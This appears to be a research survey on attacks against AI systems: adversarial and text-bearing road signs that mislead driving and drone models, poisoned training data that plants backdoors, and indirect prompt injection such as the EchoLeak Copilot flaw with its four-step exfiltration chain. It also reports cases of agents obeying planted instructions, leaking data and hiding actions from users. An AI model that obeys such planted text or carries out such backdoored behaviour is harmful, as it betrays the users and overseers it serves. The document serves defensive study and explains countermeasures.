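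Suppose the approach divides into five stretches and the pattern fools the model half the time in each. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance of making a false sign appear at least once is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A 50% success rate against the model can therefore mean near-certain failure or near-certain success, depending on what the attacker wants. The calculation treats the stretches as independent, which exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a pattern that works at 20 metres is probably more likely than average to work at 15.

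Memory does not fully explain the results, though. The one car without it resisted all six patterns the team tried on it, while two patterns fooled a car that had it. The attackers' ignorance of the cars' software probably matters as much. The test conditions may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it is on a road, because the cars moved at 5 mph. At that speed a 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds, which gives the camera many chances to detect the sign, whereas at 30 mph it takes less than four seconds.

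### Fake signs

Later work fits the prediction that false signs are easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that models classify as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past these pictures, ten times per set-up. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a nonexistent sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning.

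The trick works because people in the team's tests recognised a stop sign mainly by its lettering, while the models relied more on shape and colour. Only 21% of the people surveyed thought the team's picture contained a real stop sign. However, only 41% thought it looked like something from daily life, so it was fairly conspicuous.

The road test measured what appeared on the car's display, not whether the car would brake. The team tested braking in a simulator, where the vehicle stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs.

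### Signs that give orders

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together and answers in words, such as an instruction to brake. Developers like these models because they can cope with situations that nobody anticipated. The models can also read, so an attacker no longer has to search for a strange pattern, and a written sign may be enough. This is also indirect prompt injection, but the attacker's text is on a poster instead of in an email or web page.

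In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested it on three tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, choosing a car's next action with the driving system DriveLM, and picking out a particular vehicle from the air with the tracking system CloudTrack. They ran each task on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL, a smaller model with public weights. To design the signs, they had another language model propose short phrases, kept those that worked, and then searched for effective colours. The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's chosen answer on scenes they had not used to design the signs.

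| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL's driving result overstates the effect of the signs, because the model gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even without one. The signs caused almost all of the GPT-4o results. In a continuous flight simulation, the drone always chose the safe roof when the hazardous one had no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs after the team added one.

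The team also tested printed signs with a small robot car in a university corridor, where a second vehicle blocked its way. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed about 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

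Wording mattered more than appearance, but both had an effect. In the drone landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, and tuning the colours raised this to 73%. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) that the researchers do not yet know why. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL on most tasks, which the team attributes to its better reading of text. If that is right, better vision alone will not make newer models safe.

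*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examines attacks on household robots through printed notices on counters or walls, but the researchers fed the text directly to the model and describe their success rates as an upper bound. In *RIPA* (2026), researchers attacked robots run by language models with false readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The attack succeeded every time, even when the readings contradicted the robot's real surroundings.

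### What the attacker needs and what can go wrong

An altered sign is a less effective weapon than a computer worm because it doesn't copy itself, it affects only the vehicles that pass it, and someone has to put it up in person, perhaps in view of witnesses. That person could instead steal the stop sign, which would endanger human drivers as well. But altering the sign is easier to conceal, since a missing sign gets reported, while stickers that look like graffiti may stay up for weeks.

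The attacks require very different amounts of knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues needed access to the model itself. Burbano and colleagues needed only to send the model queries, but they assumed the attacker also knew its standing instructions, which may be hard to get for a commercial vehicle. Their attack required no contact with the vehicle, and an attacker could use a removable display and switch it off afterwards.

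The possible harm depends on how much the vehicle acts on the signs it detects. If a car only displays the speed limit, an attentive driver can ignore a false one, but a car that brakes automatically in response could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. A deceived drone could land on a crowded roof. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) wrote that the written-sign attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet, and that a self-driving car that missed a stop sign would still sense cross traffic and brake. This is somewhat reassuring about hidden signs, but less so about false ones, because the braking itself can cause the harm.

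### Defences

Training on altered images is the oldest defence. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training material and cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the improved model failed, its average confidence was still 81%. Training on random noise hardly helped, leaving the error at 86% or more. This fits the linear arithmetic, in which random changes cancel out. An attacker can still look for a kind of alteration that the developer left out of the training.

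Filters that look for suspicious patches can stop a system from detecting genuine signs. Ma and colleagues tested three against their false signs. The strongest cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs, too few for use in a car. A gentler filter kept 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

Tracking a sign over time works well against attacks that hide it, as the production cars showed. Against false signs, a car should instead require several consistent detections before it accepts a sign as real. That would defeat patterns that work only briefly or at close range. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, older false signs never caused a stop, mainly because the car recognised them too late. Their own picture still worked at 30 metres, so it would probably pass this test too.

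Map data could settle many of these cases, since a map shows whether a stop sign belongs at a junction. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States offered sign recognition, but for 12 of them found no evidence that the system used anything but the camera. However, maps go out of date, and a car that always followed the map over its camera would ignore real signs put up for roadworks.

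Comparing several sensors helps if they fail in different ways. Lidar and radar cannot read a sign, but paint does not fool them about whether a lorry is in the road. Two similar cameras offer much less protection. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo vision, which calculates distance by matching the images from two side-by-side cameras. Repeated stripes or checks disrupt the matching. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, the vehicle behind calculated that part of the car was closer than it really was, by enough to trigger braking. An ordinary fence can have a similar effect. The team changed the depth calculation to recognise repeated patterns, instead of just training on more of them.

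Adding a sensor also does not help if the system never compares the readings. *RIPA* suggests that its false lidar data worked partly because the robots' controllers did not check one sensor against another or against readings from a moment earlier.

None of this deals fully with written signs, because the camera reads them correctly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to treating text in the scene as a command, and warns that filtering out malicious text does not solve it. Burbano and colleagues considered two simple fixes and found both too narrow. A household robot could accept orders only from residents, but a car on a public road must respond to strangers, such as a worker holding a sign at roadworks. If the car ignored all text, it would miss that worker's warning. They conclude that the machine must judge whether an instruction is appropriate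 to its situation and task.

That judgement is hard to build, and a model that text can manipulate is an odd choice for the task. A system outside the model can do part of the job. The robot car in the corridor drove at an obstacle that GPT-4o had already noticed, and a separate brake, triggered by a distance sensor and unaffected by text, would have stopped it. The same brake would not keep a drone off the wrong roof. It would also stop the car for a phantom obstacle, so its sensor has to be difficult to fool.

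## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Someone who alters a model's training data can affect every copy of the model, unlike someone who alters a road sign. They can do this without access to the developer's computers, because much of the data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model at every training-set size they tested (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had thought that a larger training set gave some protection. Most experiments on poisoning during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had given the attacker a fixed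 share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, an attacker needs 1,000 poisoned documents in a training set of a million, and a million in a set of a billion.

### What the team planted and how they measured it

The team chose a low-harm backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when a short trigger phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. They could measure this directly after pre-training, whereas behaviours such as writing insecure code usually show up reliably only after further training. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

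The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The team trained each from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

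To detect gibberish they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities a model gives to each of the N tokens in a passage, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A passage in which every token has a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the team counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

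The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250 and with 500. The table gives the share of training tokens that 250 documents made up and the approximate rise in perplexity late in training, averaged over the three runs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
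| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the team found no sign that the extra text weakened the attack. They got the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether these made up 0.1% of the data or 5%.

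A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. An unusual trigger phrase probably also helps the attacker, because it rarely appears in clean text and so little in the rest of the data counteracts what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

### Why a fixed number matters

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is constant, a larger training set doesn't protect a model. An attacker would need only 250 documents, whether they make up 0.025% of a million or 0.000025% of a billion. Collecting more text also gives attackers more places to publish, so Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

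Anthropic's own account of the study plays down what attackers gain. It argues that their main difficulty is getting any particular page into a training set, not producing enough documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. This is a fair point, though one long page may not work as well as many short ones. In the German experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into a few training steps.

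### Harmful behaviour needs more poison

Gibberish is a nuisance that users notice at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could install a complex data-theft scheme in a leading model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more realistic attack. They poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

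With 0.1% of the data poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest model issued the harmful command on 92.7% of test requests that contained the trigger. The trigger was a file path that included a company's name, which an innocent user might type. This figure counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate per attempt could be as low as 8%, which is still alarming in an agent that people use all day.

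The attack worked much less often when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The same dose then worked on 10.5% of requests, and 2,500 documents, ten times the dose that reliably produced gibberish, worked on only 1.4%, in a single training run. All of these models read the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether a harmful behaviour needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data.

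### Larger models and later training

Even the 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and the evidence on how size affects poisoning is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' test, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as the models got larger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference for one brand over its rival, and the share of the effect that survived later training fell from about 40% in a 65-million-parameter model to under 15% in a 1.3-billion-parameter one. The two teams planted different things in models far smaller than the leading ones, so I would not extrapolate either trend very far.

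Very large models can carry backdoors. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the trading firm Jane Street trained them into three models of 671 billion parameters as a public puzzle. But the firm controlled the training, unlike a stranger posting on the web.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they did find that more pre-training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived three stages of clean training almost unchanged, at 92.0% after the first and 92.7% after the last. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, one round of clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted one stage earlier. Developers therefore can't count on later training to remove a backdoor,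 although it sometimes will.

### Poisoning after pre-training

An attacker can also target fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, selected sets of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

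Poisoning attacks can work with few examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports success on over 90% of triggered requests after poisoning 90 (2%) of 4,500 examples that teach refusal. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes another attack that needed as few as 90 poisoned examples. Its trigger was the length of the input, so a long conversation could set it off without anyone typing anything odd. In one demonstration, the model then tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

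The backdoored agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) leaked users' data through their tools. Combinations of two or three words triggered the backdoor more than 94% of the time, while fewer than 0.3% of ordinary queries triggered it.

Developers usually choose fine-tuning data themselves, which protects it from poisoning. An attacker would need to work for a contractor that supplies examples, contribute to a crowdsourced collection, or publish a tampered model for others to build on.

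### Who could plant the data

Many more people can influence pre-training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could once have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image collections by spending about $60 on expired web addresses listed in that collection.

Graf and colleagues studied a route that requires no purchase, posting comments under web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in training data by multiplying three shares: pages that have comments (3.4%), comments that survive text extraction (71.9%), and extracted comments that pass the quality filters (5.5%).

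0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the data, which automated posting could manage. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer attempts. But their test comments averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text. They also simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites, which may block more of the comments.

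Some people are already planting such material openly. Zhang and colleagues studied Poison Fountain, a service for website owners who object to AI companies copying their pages. It serves the companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, plausible text and code full of deliberate errors. They also studied Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, mainly to waste their time. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. One page from the Nepenthes maze, captured in 2025, is in FineWeb, a published training set that Hu and colleagues used for their models.

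This confirms that planted material reaches real training data, but not that it changed any model. Zhang and colleagues trained no model on it, and one page of nonsense among hundreds of millions almost certainly had no effect.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes how the pro-Russia Pravda network of websites tried to make chatbots repeat its propaganda. Later research found popular chatbots citing the network's sites, but this doesn't prove that their training data was poisoned, because chatbots can also cite pages they find through live search.

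### Tracking sources and filtering

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Hu and colleagues' attack weakens this argument, because the planted command fetches a program that the attacker can rewrite at any time. The argument also depends on inspection working, and so far inspection works only in part. Developers of high-risk systems will need a defence that works, since they are expected to guard against poisoning under the EU AI Act.

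One option is to track where data came from. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. They did not measure how well any of this works. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where people announce poisoning tools, because all three sites in their count came from such posts. This would have missed another 4,353 documents in Common Crawl from two sites run by the developer of a similar trap, which nobody had disclosed in the posts they collected. Those documents made up 88.5% of the planted documents they found in the archive.

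Quality filters are poor at catching poisoned data that looks legitimate. A standard code filter kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, although about two-thirds of the poisoned samples contained errors. Prose filters kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's text, depending on the filter, and rejected the rest because of its formatting, not its errors.

Filters built to find poison have not done much better on fine-tuning data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most filters found none, and the best missed more than half. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues made poison that survived 11 defences of this kind, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend adding checks on the trained model.

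### Searching the finished model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and checks whether any of them dominates the model's attention or makes its output unusually predictable. Microsoft (2026), which developed the scanner, describes it as effective, with few false alarms, on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

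The check needs the model's weights, so customers with only chatbot access can't use it, and it works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. The gibberish backdoor makes output less predictable, so that part of the check would probably not detect it. Triggers that are topics rather than phrases are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 samples drawn from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter had anything to do with it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger. This worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

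Another approach compares the weights of a suspect model with those of clean ones. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor its developers tried in three families of small models. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they were trained with smaller adjustments at each step. A correction removed those false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, also describes many detectors as extremely sensitive to training settings. This is a problem for anyone checking a downloaded model, because its publisher chose the settings.

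*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor. A flag is enough for a customer, who can choose another model, but is less useful to the developer, who may have to retrain from scratch. Retraining is a far slower remedy than the repairs that programmers posted within days of the 1988 worm.

Ordinary testing before release is the weakest check, because testers are unlikely to happen to use the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and never issued the harmful command on a standard set of command-line tasks. They therefore recommend controlling what the agent may do, for example by isolating it and requiring a person to approve risky commands. They did not test these controls, but the reasoning is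 sound for this attack. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a command that downloads and executes a stranger's program, and software outside the model can block that command.

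## Hidden instructions in an email: the 2025 Microsoft Copilot flaw

To poison a model, an attacker has to reach its training data, but indirect prompt injection works on a finished model. The attacker only needs to put text where the model will read it, such as in an email that an office assistant processes. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, discovered that one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential company data, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. The team called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

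### From the inbox to the attacker

Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, such as Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee can open and gives the relevant passages to a language model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the model answer from company documents that were never in its training data, but it also lets anyone who can email the employee add to what the model reads.

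Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account. In general terms, it had four steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Microsoft had a filter that looked for instructions aimed at the AI, but the attacker worded these as an ordinary business request to the human reader, and the filter let them through.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search picks up the email together with confidential internal files.
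3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes sensitive details from those files into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links, but it missed the format the attacker chose.
4. The employee's software treats the address as the location of a picture and tries to load it, which sends the details out. The software would load pictures only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch a page from anywhere.

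The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Copilot could not send emails by itself. Data could leave through the software that displayed its answers, which would not have appeared on a list of the assistant's tools.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use. That is a little strong, since only researchers are known to have used it. Willison (2025) wrote in his blog entry *11th June 2025* that he had already seen this type of attack in a dozen products. Those attacks required the victim to click on a link, but EchoLeak did not, which is why security researchers call it a "zero-click" flaw.

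Copilot met all three conditions that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". It had access to private data, read text that an attacker might have written, and had a way to send data out.

### The repair

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and both disclosed it publicly on 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix the flaw for every customer at once, whereas sites had to patch their own machines in 1988.

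Nobody appears to have been harmed. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use, and according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft said that bad actors had not accessed sensitive user data. Microsoft was better placed to check than its customers, but outsiders have to rely on its statement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

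The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. A hidden instruction in an email could make the tool search the inbox and send what it found to the attacker's web page. The tool sent the data from its servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might never have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There was no known campaign against users in this case either.

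Microsoft mainly changed the systems around the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, the company began removing certain links and images from outside messages, and reportedly gave customers options to keep such messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. This closed the route Aim Labs had found but did not give the model a reliable way to ignore instructions in a stranger's email. François Deruty of the French security company Sekoia, interviewed in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, said in October 2026 that defences had adapted since EchoLeak but that the principle behind the attack still held.

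### Why the model follows the email

The model receives the stranger's email and the employee's question as one run of text, and the email is hard to check beforehand. A web form can reject anything in its date field that is not a date, but Reddy and Gujral point out that free text has no fixed format to check against. "Please compile the latest project figures" is a normal sentence in an email. Whether it is information or a command depends on who wrote it, to whom, and what the person using the assistant wants done about it. None of that is in the words themselves, so a filter that searches for suspicious phrases can miss a politely worded attack.

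Developers can put labels around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that work through a command line. On a set of tasks where attacks had been especially successful, labels cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to about 26%, and explicit warnings about planted instructions cut it to 14.3%. But a label is also text, so an attacker can imitate it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which forged markers were among the most effective tricks against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

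A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would also be much less useful. A programming agent, for example, needs to follow the installation guides it reads. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as one more step in the job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, so a user who checked only the result would usually have seen no problem.

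Copilot's filters and image loading had errors that Microsoft could correct, much like the error in fingerd. But following instructions is what makes the model useful, and in this case it followed instructions from the wrong person. Training can make this rarer, but a new wording may still work. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), like David C, doubts that the problem can be solved once and for all.

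### How often it happens outside laboratories

Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion web pages. It looked for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each one was out of place, and then had people review the results. The review was necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection. In April 2026, Google reported finding pranks, requests to summarise a page fairly, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and text meant to drive AI crawlers away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others to delete files. Most seemed to be written by individual website authors who were experimenting or joking, and none were as sophisticated as the attacks in published research.

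The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples it had found on live websites. One gave AI agents full instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, while others were meant to delete files or obtain secret access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests some attackers share tools.

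Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The website's own operator had planted about 81% of the instructions, often to confuse or identify AI crawlers, and the most common template is just a request for random numbers. Outsiders posting comments planted under 2%. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already had the instruction then.

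This is a minimum. A keyword search misses unusual wording and most other languages, and an attacker can show the instruction only to AI visitors. Common Crawl also contains no private email, which was the route used in EchoLeak. Later reports come closer to it:

- In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text that tried to push AI agents into cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes.
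- In October, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted the reader and the reader's AI assistant in the same email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the hidden text could make the assistant present the message as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.
- Ox Security examined add-ons for AI agents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* gives the results. Planted instructions or tampered tool descriptions appeared in 26% of the suspicious "skills" (packages of instructions that an agent loads) and in 22% of the suspicious servers that connect agents to tools. These are shares of the add-ons that Ox had already flagged, not of all add-ons.

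These reports show that people are attempting such attacks, but there is much less evidence that they succeed. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point told Clubic about a business that used AI agents to read its security logs. Attackers sent web requests containing an instruction to stop logging traffic from their address for ten minutes, and the logs recorded it. The agent obeyed, and a later message returned it to normal. Merveille's account is second-hand and the business is unnamed, but the method would have left few traces to report.

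### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

A more capable model could be harder or easier to fool. It should be better at spotting a trick, but also at finding hidden text and following complicated instructions. GPT-4o's better reading may have made it easier to fool with written signs than the smaller InternVL.

AgentDojo, a widely used test from 2024, gave agents a fixed set of tasks with tools for email, banking, calendars and shopping. Dziemian and colleagues argue that fixed tests go out of date quickly, because they keep using old attacks on old models while real attackers adapt. They cite defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% that adaptive attackers later got past.

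They therefore held a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models of the time. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, hid it from the user. In one scenario, the attack was a marketing email that had to make an assistant mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

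More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the correlation between attackers' success rate and the models' scores on a test of advanced scientific knowledge was only −0.31. With 13 models, that could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had nearly the same science score, about 85%, but attackers succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. The developer and its training methods appeared to matter more than capability. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more resistant.

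Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, −0.28, using a different knowledge test and 19 models. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. GPT-5 was hijacked in 26.3% of runs, more often than both the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%) and the small GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). The lowest figure, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short, so it is weak evidence of resistance.

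These rates also depend on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding products that used the same models, only 22% worked again. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often fail when repeated on the same model in the same setting.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether larger models resist planted instructions better. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages with real planted instructions. Small models followed the instructions 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for commercial ones. In six cases a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports something closer to the opposite for instructions that take effect later in a conversation. Of the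 two most capable models it tested, one pursued seven of the nine harmful goals and the other pursued all nine, while the smaller Qwen models were vulnerable almost only to one.

A model's capability alone probably does little to determine how well it resists prompt injection, and developers can probably improve resistance by training for it. The 2026 system cards, in which developers publish their test results, support this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a July comparison based on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly better than GPT-5.5's 20.8%.

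Anthropic published that comparison itself, and such rankings can change from one test to another. One reason, given in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is that the automated attacker in a related Gray Swan test had trained against Claude models. The order of OpenAI's own models also changes. Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, resisted attacks better than its smaller relatives in the Gray Swan test but did slightly worse in OpenAI's tests, at 3.77% against 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

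A score of zero needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In February, VentureBeat reported a similar zero for Opus 4.6 over 200 attempts in a coding environment. A few months later, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with extra safeguards (VentureBeat, 2026). Opus 4.8 probably scored worse because it faced a harder test.

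### From success rates to yearly risk

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an assistant reads a great deal. The following example is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose an assistant reads 200 outside items a day, such as emails and web pages, 1 in 1,000 of them is hostile, and a hostile item succeeds 1% of the time:

200 × 365 = 73,000 outside items a year

73,000 ÷ 1,000 = 73 hostile items

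73 × 0.01 = 0.73 hijacks per user a year

A company with 10,000 such users should expect 7,300 hijacks a year, or 20 a day.

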